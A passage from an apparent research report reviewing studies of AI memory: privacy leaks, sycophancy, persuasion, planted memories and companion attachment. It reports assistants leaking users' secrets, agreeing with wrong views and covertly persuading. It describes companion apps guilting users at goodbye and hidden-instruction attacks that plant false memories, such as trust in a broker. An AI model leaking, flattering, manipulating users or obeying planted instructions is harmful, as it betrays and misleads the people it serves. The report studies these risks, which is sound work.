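Training can also make models less likely to reveal details in the wrong setting. When Goel and colleagues removed the 10% of the sympathetic conversations that did the most damage, one model's accuracy fell by 14.9% instead of 24.3%. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge what belongs in each setting. Before this training, the model had exposed about 26% of the details after 48 of Mireshghallah and colleagues' tasks, with five attempts at each. Afterward, the share stayed below 5%.

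### Newer models and longer use

Companies have already replaced the newest flagship models in these comparisons, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their successors may leak less, but the earlier results give no reason to assume that each new model will. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out at about the same time and were equally good at using helpful memories, yet Gemini leaked in more than three times as many of Pulipaka and colleagues' cases.

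More recent tests still find high rates. *HEAMS* (November 2026) used 729 tasks in which an assistant had to pass on some details and withhold others. The assistant revealed 1.2% of the details it should have withheld when it had no memory, and 50.8% when all the memories were in its input.

Memory also raised the share of helpful answers from 33.9% to 94.7%, but most of the helpful answers given with memory revealed something they shouldn't have. With memory, 29.1% of answers were helpful and revealed nothing improper, compared with 33.2% without it. A memory system that passed on only what a task required reached 46.0%.

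This is stronger evidence against indiscriminate memory than a leak rate alone, because it measures benefit and harm in the same answers. But the result depends on counting any answer with a leak as a failure. A user who needs a letter tonight and reads it before sending might reasonably prefer a helpful draft, even if they have to delete one sentence.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (October 2026) followed 300 invented users over 80 sessions each. By the later sessions, every model leaked more with memory than without it, and the gap generally widened over time. In early sessions, however, memory could reduce leakage, in one model for up to about half the sessions. One reason was that users had shorter sessions and typed less when the assistant had memory, so the record of what they had said grew more slowly at first. A test that stopped after a few sessions could therefore have suggested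 that memory protects privacy. Here too, memory improved the answers.

### When the assistant sends the message itself

In most of these tests, nobody received the text the model wrote. Jarin and colleagues instead tested whether a commercial product would send remembered details to another person. They used Gemini because it was the only one of the five products they studied that completed tasks such as sending email by itself during their experiments.

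Gemini had access to both its memory and the invented users' earlier chats. The researchers counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in the delivered email but nobody had mentioned it in the current conversation. Gemini leaked the detail 31.9% of the time. Of the 83 details, 59 (71%) leaked at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and surgery after a miscarriage. Gemini leaked only about 10% of identifiers, such as official numbers.

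The researchers assumed that the request behind the email was hostile or unintended, as when an attacker hides instructions in a document that the user gives to the assistant. Users should therefore not expect the same rates when they ask Gemini to email a colleague. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

It shows that Gemini's safeguards at the time could fail under such conditions, and that the resulting email could be sent to someone. With no draft to check, the user may find out only when the recipient replies.

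### Cases among real users

Well-documented cases of an assistant revealing a real person's remembered secret to the wrong recipient are hard to find. Dash and colleagues analyzed the donated ChatGPT histories but did not track whether stored memories appeared in later messages to other people.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that assistants rarely reveal remembered details in the wrong setting. Suppose an assistant drafts a tenant's message to a landlord and mentions the tenant's depression. If the tenant notices the sentence, they will delete it and have little reason to report it. If they miss it, they may never find out, because the landlord will probably assume they chose to mention it.

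Defenders of memory can still fairly point out that hundreds of millions of people use these products, and some would surely have complained publicly if assistants exposed secrets in ordinary letters as often as the worst models do in tests. Real users probably store fewer sensitive details than the invented users in those tests, and many of their requests have no recipient.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by searching donated chat histories for drafts addressed to other people and checking whether the drafts contain details the user had mentioned only in earlier conversations. They would still need to ask the donors which drafts they sent.

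## Does memory make assistants more agreeable or persuasive?

An assistant that remembers a user's beliefs may agree with them when it should object. It may also use what it remembers about the user to find arguments more likely to change their mind. Researchers have studied agreement mainly by scoring models' answers, and persuasion by asking people for their opinions. So far, personal information has affected models' answers much more than people's opinions.

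### Advice for people in the wrong

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real users' chat histories to test agreement, whereas most such tests use invented users. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 queries each.

The researchers then asked five models ten questions about personal conflicts. They adapted the questions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose cases where the forum had decided that the poster did. An answer counted as "agreement sycophancy" if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from that history. The table shows changes in percentage points.

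| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini excused the user in under a third of its answers without a memory profile and in roughly three-quarters with one. Surprisingly, the short profile had a larger effect than the whole chat history it came from. This may be because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the chat histories did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user.

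Two other results support the researchers. In the two models they could check, agreement did not depend on how accurately the model understood the student's personality. In three models, unrelated conversations with no personal details raised agreement by 5 to 15 points. Some of the increase therefore has little to do with knowing the user. This finding would not help users much if products also combine memories with instructions to personalise.

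Jain and colleagues also measured "perspective sycophancy", or framing information to suit the user's outlook. Two models each explained a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics. Adding the chat history made no significant difference overall. But the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing. This part of the study did not test memory profiles. It is debatable whether the effect is a fault, since a model that has to pick one policy could reasonably pick one the user might like.

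### How a correction gets lost

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, examined the effects of using software to turn a conversation into notes. Their test, MIST, consists of science and medical questions and short moral dilemmas. For each one, a language model plays a user who states a mistaken view and sticks to it after a second model, playing the assistant, politely corrects it. A third model then answers the question, given either the full conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system extracted from it.

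Let c be the correct answer and b the wrong answer that the user's view favours. Let y₀ be the model's answer with no context, and y its answer with the conversation or the notes. The sycophancy rate is

P(y = b | y₀ = c)

This is the share of questions where the model was right on its own but switched to the user's wrong answer. The rates for the moral dilemmas follow.

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
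|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

All three memory systems raised the rate in all five models. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where the highest rate was 14.4% and MiniMax did slightly better with MemOS's notes than with the full conversation. Models may be harder to sway on these questions because they can check a note against facts they learned in training.

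The notes mislead the model more than the conversation does, even though they contain less of the user's mistake. One possible reason is that they leave out doubts and corrections. Suppose the tenant with the broken heating writes, "I suppose I can just stop paying rent until it's fixed?" The assistant replies that this could lead to eviction, and the tenant says that a friend got away with it. A system that stores short facts about the user might save "The user believes tenants can withhold rent until repairs are done." This is a fair report of the tenant's view, but it omits the tenant's doubt and the assistant's warning. A model that reads it months later sees only a settled opinion, and may draft a letter saying that the tenant will stop paying rent.

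The MIST results fit this explanation. Mem0 reduced each conversation about a moral dilemma to an average of 47 tokens (words or parts of words), taken mainly from what the user had said. GPT-5.2's rate with Mem0 was therefore almost the same whether the simulated assistant had agreed with the user (43.7%) or firmly contradicted them (42.1%). Zep also keeps some of what the assistant said, and with its notes the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant objected. With Mem0, a correction was much more likely to survive when the user gave in and repeated the correct view, which lowered the rate to 6.9%.

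Bensal and colleagues identify extraction as the main cause, but their results suggest that how the notes are presented also matters. The rate on moral dilemmas was 31.2% when they presented extracted notes as memories and 20.0% when they presented the notes as ordinary chat. It was 21.4% when they presented the full conversation as a set of memories. This fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion that the wording around a memory can influence a model as much as the memory does.

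The effect can be reduced. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of similar length that covered both speakers, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Notes can also improve answers. When the user had been right, Mem0's notes led the model to correct most of the moral judgements it had got wrong by itself, although there were few such errors.

An assistant's agreement is much weaker evidence if it endorses wrong moral views 41% of the time rather than 6%. Suppose a user thinks a moral view is as likely to be right as wrong, and that the assistant endorses correct views 95% of the time. If it endorses wrong views 6% of the time, its agreement should raise the user's confidence to about 94%, because the odds are 95 to 6. If it endorses them 41% of the time, the odds are 95 to 41, and confidence should rise only to about 70%. The 95% is an assumption, but whatever its exact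 value, the user can't tell from the agreement which kind of assistant wrote it.

### False memories and matching profiles

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, distinguish three types of sycophancy in assistants with memory:

- Fact-level sycophancy is accepting a false statement, such as a wrong claim about a user's hobby.
- Value-level sycophancy is always taking the user's side in a moral or social dispute.
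- Memory-level sycophancy is confirming something that the user never told the assistant. For example, a tenant might write "as I told you, I've already sent two letters", and the assistant might agree although it has no record of any letters.

Scores ranged from 0 for complete sycophancy to 100 for complete resistance. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 on facts, 83.4 on values and 68.5 on false memories. With four memory methods, its scores fell to 37.8–44.4 on facts, 43.4–51.0 on values and 22.2–26.8 on false memories. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.4 on false memories even without memory, so memory worsened an existing weakness.

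The researchers wrote these questions to invite agreement, much as Pulipaka and colleagues did for the cases in which the median model failed 97% of the time. Both results can show how much a model's behaviour changes when it gets a memory, but not how often an assistant flatters someone in ordinary use.

A different comparison helps separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of having extra text. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. Before each message they placed a one-paragraph description of that user, a description of someone else, or nothing. They counted agreement as a failure only if the user's claim called for a challenge.

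The matching description raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while the mismatched one hardly changed it. All 14 models agreed more with the matching description, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Unlike in the study by Jain and colleagues, the effect depended on whether the information was about the right person. The results may differ because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit a particular invented user, whereas the Reddit conflicts were unrelated to the students' lives. For example, a false claim about nursing may look more credible when the profile describes a nurse.

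The increase was smaller, at 2.4 to 3.5 points, when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Long conversations about science and maths slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, but long personal conversations increased it, even when they came from a different user. So the effect does not come only from matching the user's identity. A personal tone may be enough to make some models less likely to object.

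The increases range from almost nothing to more than 50 points, partly because the studies used different models, questions and definitions of sycophancy. None of them tested the memory that ChatGPT or Gemini builds for its own users. Jain and colleagues explain that companies don't give researchers access to those features through the developer interface. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini to put test questions to their own chatbots. The answers differed from those the models gave in standard tests, so sycophancy rates measured in the laboratory could be higher or lower than those in the products.

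### Personal information and persuasion

Research on persuasion examines almost the opposite of agreeableness, because a system has to disagree with someone to change their mind. It usually concerns arguments about politics or products rather than emotional pressure, such as a companion might apply when a user says goodbye.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic facts about the opponent, such as demographic details. GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was larger when it had these facts. Without them, the advantage was slight and could easily have been due to chance.

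Comparing GPT-4 with humans does not establish that personal information makes AI persuasive, though people often cite this result as evidence that it does. GPT-4 could clearly beat humans when it has the information and not clearly beat them when it doesn't, even if its own persuasiveness changes very little. A better test compares a model that has the information with the same model without it.

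In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared personalised and non-personalised AI persuasion in three large experiments with adults in the United Kingdom. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for holding it. The researchers trained others on conversations that included details such as age, gender and party. Across all methods, personalisation moved opinion by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no single method added more than one point.

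By comparison, telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. If that estimate is right, knowing about the person had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

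Argyle et al. (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailoring a political message to its reader persuaded people little more than one generic message did. However, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite experiments by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages matched to people's personality or politics were more persuasive than untailored ones, including in marketing. Advertisers may therefore gain more from personal information than political campaigners do.

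AI can be very persuasive with little information about the user. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points in text conversations. The models averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters 54. When the researchers restricted a model to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The models' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, which does not require memory.

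The systems in these experiments received a few facts from a questionnaire for a single message or conversation, so none used persistent memory as this report defines it. A year of chats would reveal far more, including which arguments had persuaded the person before. The small effect of demographic facts therefore does not rule out a larger effect of memory.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion over a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters, mostly in California and Florida, to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone,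 whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end of eight weeks, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

The covert arguments moved opinion on a proposal to pay adults $1,500 a month by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the researchers detected a shift from the covert arguments, but it was about a tenth as large as the shift from the open conversation.

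The chatbot had few opportunities for covert persuasion. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because users whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. A passing remark is also weaker than a conversation about the subject. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in the median covert conversation, compared with 212 in the median open one.

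Timing also accounts for some of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many people in the covert group had last heard the argument days or weeks earlier. Covert persuasion had a larger effect among users who had an opening for it in the final 24 hours, though still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

This chatbot had a form of persistent memory. Users could bring a document of their preferences and history from their previous AI system, and the chatbot received it with every conversation. But all three groups had this feature, so the experiment can't show whether memory made the arguments more or less effective. It does show that access to such information isn't enough to make a chatbot good at covert persuasion.

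Memory might still have helped if the researchers had used it differently, since they limited the chatbot to one brief mention per conversation. A system designed to persuade could remember that a user worries about losing their job, return to that worry each week, and drop arguments the user had already rejected. Users would also be more likely to notice what it was doing. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

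### An experiment that varied memory

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind randomly assigned 992 participants to chatbots with different kinds of memory. The participants talked to them about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, a second group's received summaries of the earlier sessions, and a third group's had a profile based on a questionnaire.

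After the last session, participants had to come up with plausible uses for a household object, and believed that their bonus partly depended on it. The chatbot offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants whose chatbot had memory did not accept more of the impossible suggestions than those whose chatbot had none, which suggests that memory did not make them trust it blindly. They did accept about half a plausible suggestion more on average, but that result came from an exploratory analysis and may be chance, and accepting plausible suggestions was the right thing to do anyway.

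After the first session, participants in the memory group also reported being less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. Memory can't have caused this, because the chatbot had no earlier sessions to remember. But it already had instructions to personalise, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. Once again, the instructions had an effect that, in a less careful comparison, would have looked like an effect of memory.

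| Experiment | What the system knew about the person | Did it test persistent memory? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Basic demographic facts, in some debates | No | GPT-4's advantage over humans was larger with the facts |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions and reasons, sometimes demographics | No | Personalisation added 0.43 points |
| Velez and colleagues | Preferences and history, if the user supplied them | No, because all groups had it | 1 point for covert persuasion, 21 for open |
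| Akbulut and colleagues | Summaries of up to four earlier sessions | Yes | No rise in accepting impossible suggestions |

The experiment lasted only five days, and the researchers planned the sample size to detect fairly modest effects, not very small ones. The chatbot also did not try to change anyone's mind. The results are therefore evidence against a large, rapid increase in blind trust, but they provide little evidence about an assistant that someone has used for years.

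In one of its exploratory findings, people in all groups revealed more personal details as the days went on, but the number grew faster with memory, although they did not report sharing more. This may matter more over a longer period. If the pattern continues outside the experiment, memory would encourage users to reveal more about themselves, which would make the memory more detailed.

### Planted memories

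People other than the user and the company can also steer an assistant through its memory. In a web page, email or document that the assistant will read, they can hide an instruction to remember something. For example, a page about mortgages might contain an instruction to remember that the user trusts a particular broker. If the assistant stores this, it may recommend the broker weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the page.

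The audit by Jarin and colleagues found that some products stored more from pasted documents that contained words like "remember", so it is easy to imagine outsiders influencing what an assistant stores. MIST shows that a note's content can change a model's answer even if the note is wrong. These findings don't establish how often outsiders succeed in doing this to real users, or how many users then follow the recommendation.

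Planted memories would be hard to discover. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch a company's covert campaign by asking its chatbot the same questions over time and looking for changes in the answers. That could work for instructions that affect everyone, but a planted memory affects only one account. An auditor with a new account would see nothing unusual, and the user would have to find the entry on a memory page that may not show everything.

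### Changed answers and changed beliefs

There is good evidence that memory can make an assistant's answers worse, at least in tests. A profile or a few extracted notes produced far more unwarranted agreement in some models but had little or no effect in others. None of these tests measured whether anyone's beliefs changed. MIST and the tests by Hu and Bhattacharjee and their colleagues had no real users, and the students in Jain and colleagues' study rated political explanations but did not report whether they had changed their minds.

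In experiments cited by Akbulut and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. Those experiments did not vary the assistant's memory. There is evidence that memory can make answers more sycophantic and that sycophantic answers can influence people, but no experiment has yet tested both steps in the same users.

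The weak results for personalised and covert persuasion are only partly reassuring, because most of those experiments measured whether a system could change people's minds. An assistant that is too agreeable would instead leave their existing views in place. If the tenant still believes in November that withholding rent is safe, a survey of changed opinions would record no effect, even if a second warning from the assistant would have changed the tenant's mind.

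## Does memory deepen attachment and pressure in companion apps?

A companion can influence its user by making it hard to log off, even if it doesn't change any opinions. Memory could add to this pressure, partly because of what companions tend to remember. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports that companions and assistants share the same memory mechanisms, but companions more explicitly keep the history of the relationship. One companion, Miru, has instructions to attend to the user's emotional triggers. A memory component called Ombre Brain lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. Memories like these could help a companion be considerate, but they could also be used to make a user feel guilty about leaving.

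### Pressure at the goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish) respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

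| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Describes the user as unable to leave without permission | 13.4% |
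| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app, never did. The average is 37.4% without Flourish and 31.2% with it.

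The two coders nearly always agreed, but readers may still dispute their categories. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave" more clearly exploits a person's feelings instead of giving a reason to stay.

The audit shows that apps apply pressure, but not that memory causes it. The researchers used new accounts or new chats so that nothing would carry over from earlier conversations, and they said goodbye after only a few messages. An app with months of history might apply more pressure, or a more personal kind. For example, it could tell a user who once mentioned insomnia that they never sleep well after an early goodbye, a reply this audit could not have detected.

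De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They asked 1,161 US adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion responded with a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the neutral goodbye and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". They sent an average of 3.6 messages after that reply, compared with 0.2 after the neutral one. After the other four manipulative replies, they stayed for an average of 42 to 63 seconds.

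The paper's abstract says that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×". The increase is in the number of messages, which was close to zero after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic kept participants in the conversation about 80 seconds longer. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. In three-quarters of 250 conversations where people wrote back after a manipulative reply, they said again that they were leaving.

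In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so evidently a tactic that relies on curiosity doesn't require much of a relationship. Tactics that rely on guilt may require more of one, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen them. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a year of shared history, since it compared conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot that differed by only ten minutes.

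Companies have some commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics. When 1,137 adults each read one of these exchanges, those who saw the restraint message rated their intention to quit such an app at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. But the "one more thing" message, which held people longest, scored 43, so it did not detectably raise the intention to quit.

### A trial that varied memory

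The best evidence on whether memory itself deepens attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly varied the chatbot's warmth, the topic and whether the chatbot had memory of earlier conversations. They controlled warmth by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. Warmer versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and showed an interest in the relationship, while colder ones were formal and distant. The topic was either personal and emotional matters or UK policy. Half the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them, while the other half started afresh each time.

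The table shows average differences on 100-point scales, except in the last row, which uses standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Warm rather than cold | Emotional rather than political topics | Memory rather than none |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | +2.1 | No significant effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
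| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |
| Emotional health after a month | No significant effect | −0.06 SD | No significant effect |

Warmth also made people sadder when the week's conversations ended (by 6.0 points) and feel more understood (by 10.3). Emotional topics had the largest effect on reliance, raising it by 8.6 points. Reliance covers acting on the chatbot's advice and wishing to consult it between sessions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory improved some markers of the relationship but "mostly had null effects".

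Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose chatbot had memory gave an average score of 83.6, compared with 33.0 for those whose chatbot did not. But even without memory, the warm versions seemed considerably more personalised to participants than the cold ones. Part of the feeling of being known may therefore come from the chatbot's manner rather than from stored information.

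These averages could still hide an effect in companions, which are nearly always warm. Let A be a user's attachment, M be 1 with memory and 0 without it, and W be 1 for a warm chatbot and 0 for a cold one. Then

A = a + bM + cW + dMW

In a trial with equal numbers of warm and cold chatbots, the average effect of memory on attachment is midway between its effects with each kind. In a hypothetical case, memory might lower attachment by three points with a cold chatbot, perhaps because being remembered by something so distant is unsettling, and raise it by three with a warm one. The average effect would then be zero, so anyone interested in companions needs the effect of memory in warm chatbots specifically.

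Participants in the trial were also paid to have about 20 short conversations with a chatbot they had not chosen. The trial is good evidence that memory doesn't quickly produce strong attachment in the general population, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who has confided in the same companion every night for two years.

In a smaller experiment, *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot presented as familiar with one presented as a stranger, over two sessions. Overall, participants' desire to continue did not differ significantly between the two. But they preferred the familiar chatbot when the first session asked for facts and the second for feelings, so an appearance of shared history may be more welcome when intimacy develops gradually.

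### Loneliness, dependence and wellbeing

Attachment to a companion is not necessarily harmful. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which conversations with an AI companion relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. The University of Sussex's *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* draws on feedback from 4,000 users of a mental health app and reports that their wellbeing improved when they developed emotional intimacy with the AI. However, people who felt better may also have grown closer to the app as a result, and those it didn't help may have left without giving feedback.

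Randomised trials show less benefit over longer periods. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones right after a conversation, but the advantage shrank over the month. Neither warmth nor memory improved emotional or social health. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, but their emotional health was about the same as that of people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional conversations seem to have been a missed chance to improve emotional health more than a cause of harm.

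Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but were increasingly sad to stop talking to it, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that warm chatbots produce one extra case for every 23 people who use them instead of cold ones. The estimate is one for every 11 when warm chatbots used for emotional conversations are compared with cold ones used for politics. The classification depends only on whether liking and sadness rose or fell, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed.

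*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial that assigned people to three weeks of either the companion app Replika or word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This is a reason not to treat every companion habit as an addiction, though it doesn't rule out dependence among a minority of users. Since the trial compared a companion with games, it can't isolate the effect of memory.

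Interviews and diaries can show what dependence is like for the people who develop it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants described turning to companions more and more for reassurance after confiding in them and receiving support. One felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Loneliness may explain this person's attachment at least as well as the companion's memory does.

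### When a companion forgets

Users often notice a companion's memory most when it fails. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers aged 13 to 17. One user kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, without success. Others wrote biographies for their companions, saved prompts, or copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. During an outage, one user found the wait unbearable and built a replacement for the platform with an AI coding tool.

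Some posts described severe distress. One user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable, and another felt that a model update had left a character dead. A third wanted a character's familiar phrases, emojis and excited punctuation back. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that losing these could change who the companion seemed to be, even if the conversation history survived. So these users were attached to more than shared memories. One said that a copy of the character on another service would feel like somebody else.

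A companion's forgetting might even deepen attachment, because someone who has spent weeks rebuilding its past may find it harder to leave after so much work. If so, better memory would spare users some labour and distress, and might make them slightly less attached.

The posts also describe the kind of guilt that De Freitas and colleagues did not detect after a single conversation. One user's character seemed upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while. Another user knew the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing somebody at school because this seemed to hurt it. Attachment also cost some users money, including one who kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. But teenagers described benefits as well. One practised romantic conversations with an AI and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

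Accounts like these can show that an experience occurs and suggest how it develops, but they can't show how common it is. People who post about a companion are likely to have stronger feelings about it than those who don't, and the researchers' search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or problems in daily life. The social, moral and academic costs of dependence are the subject of 1,730 posts, or 44% of the sample, but this is not an estimate of the share of teenage companion users who experience them. A model also estimated which posts were by teenagers. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenage were, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

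### A chatbot with hidden goals

A companion with a memory can also plan where to take a conversation. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it over roughly a month. Before each session, a second model read the participant's entire history and wrote a profile, a set of memories and goals for the next conversation. In some weeks Day had instructions to pursue topics in depth, and in others to act bored and change the subject. Participants learned about this only in an interview at the end.

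Many had sensed that Day was steering them. They described the persistent version as pushy, and one participant said that Day had "a mind of its own". They also steered the conversation themselves by answering questions with questions, changing the subject or ending the session. After seeing the profiles and goals, some felt empowered, while others became disillusioned with the relationship. Twelve wanted more control, such as a way to tell Day to stop probing when they were tired.

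In interviews by Yun and colleagues, 13 of the 22 participants became more confident and forthcoming when the chatbot, Day, remembered details about them. This fits the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot with memory increased their disclosures faster. But Yun and colleagues had no version of Day without memory, and they instructed it to present itself as human. They also recruited few participants, mostly in their twenties, through personal contacts. The interviews show how memory can make a chatbot seem to have intentions, but they can't establish how much memory contributed to that impression.

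### Claims in court

Plaintiffs allege in court that chatbots have harmed their users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against the company in October 2026, and that private plaintiffs brought five more complaints. Many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta had settled in August. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three suits in San Francisco that accuse OpenAI of negligence that caused a 15-year-old's death and harmed other people's mental health. These are allegations, not court findings.

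A finding that a chatbot had harmed someone would not establish that its memory caused the harm. To show that, a plaintiff would need more specific evidence, such as transcripts in which the chatbot used an old disclosure to discourage the user from seeking help. A plaintiff could also reasonably object to a lapse in memory, for example if the chatbot remembered a user's hobbies but not that they had talked about suicide the week before.

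### Separating memory from the other explanations

Warmth currently has the strongest experimental support as a cause of attachment. The evidence includes the trial by Kirk and colleagues and a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard, cited in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), in which deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted an artificial agent and how willing they were to continue. Constant availability may also contribute. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that companions are there at any hour, at little or no cost, and that users need not worry about annoying them. But people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became sadder about stopping even though they had only a few minutes a day, so some attachment can form without unlimited access.

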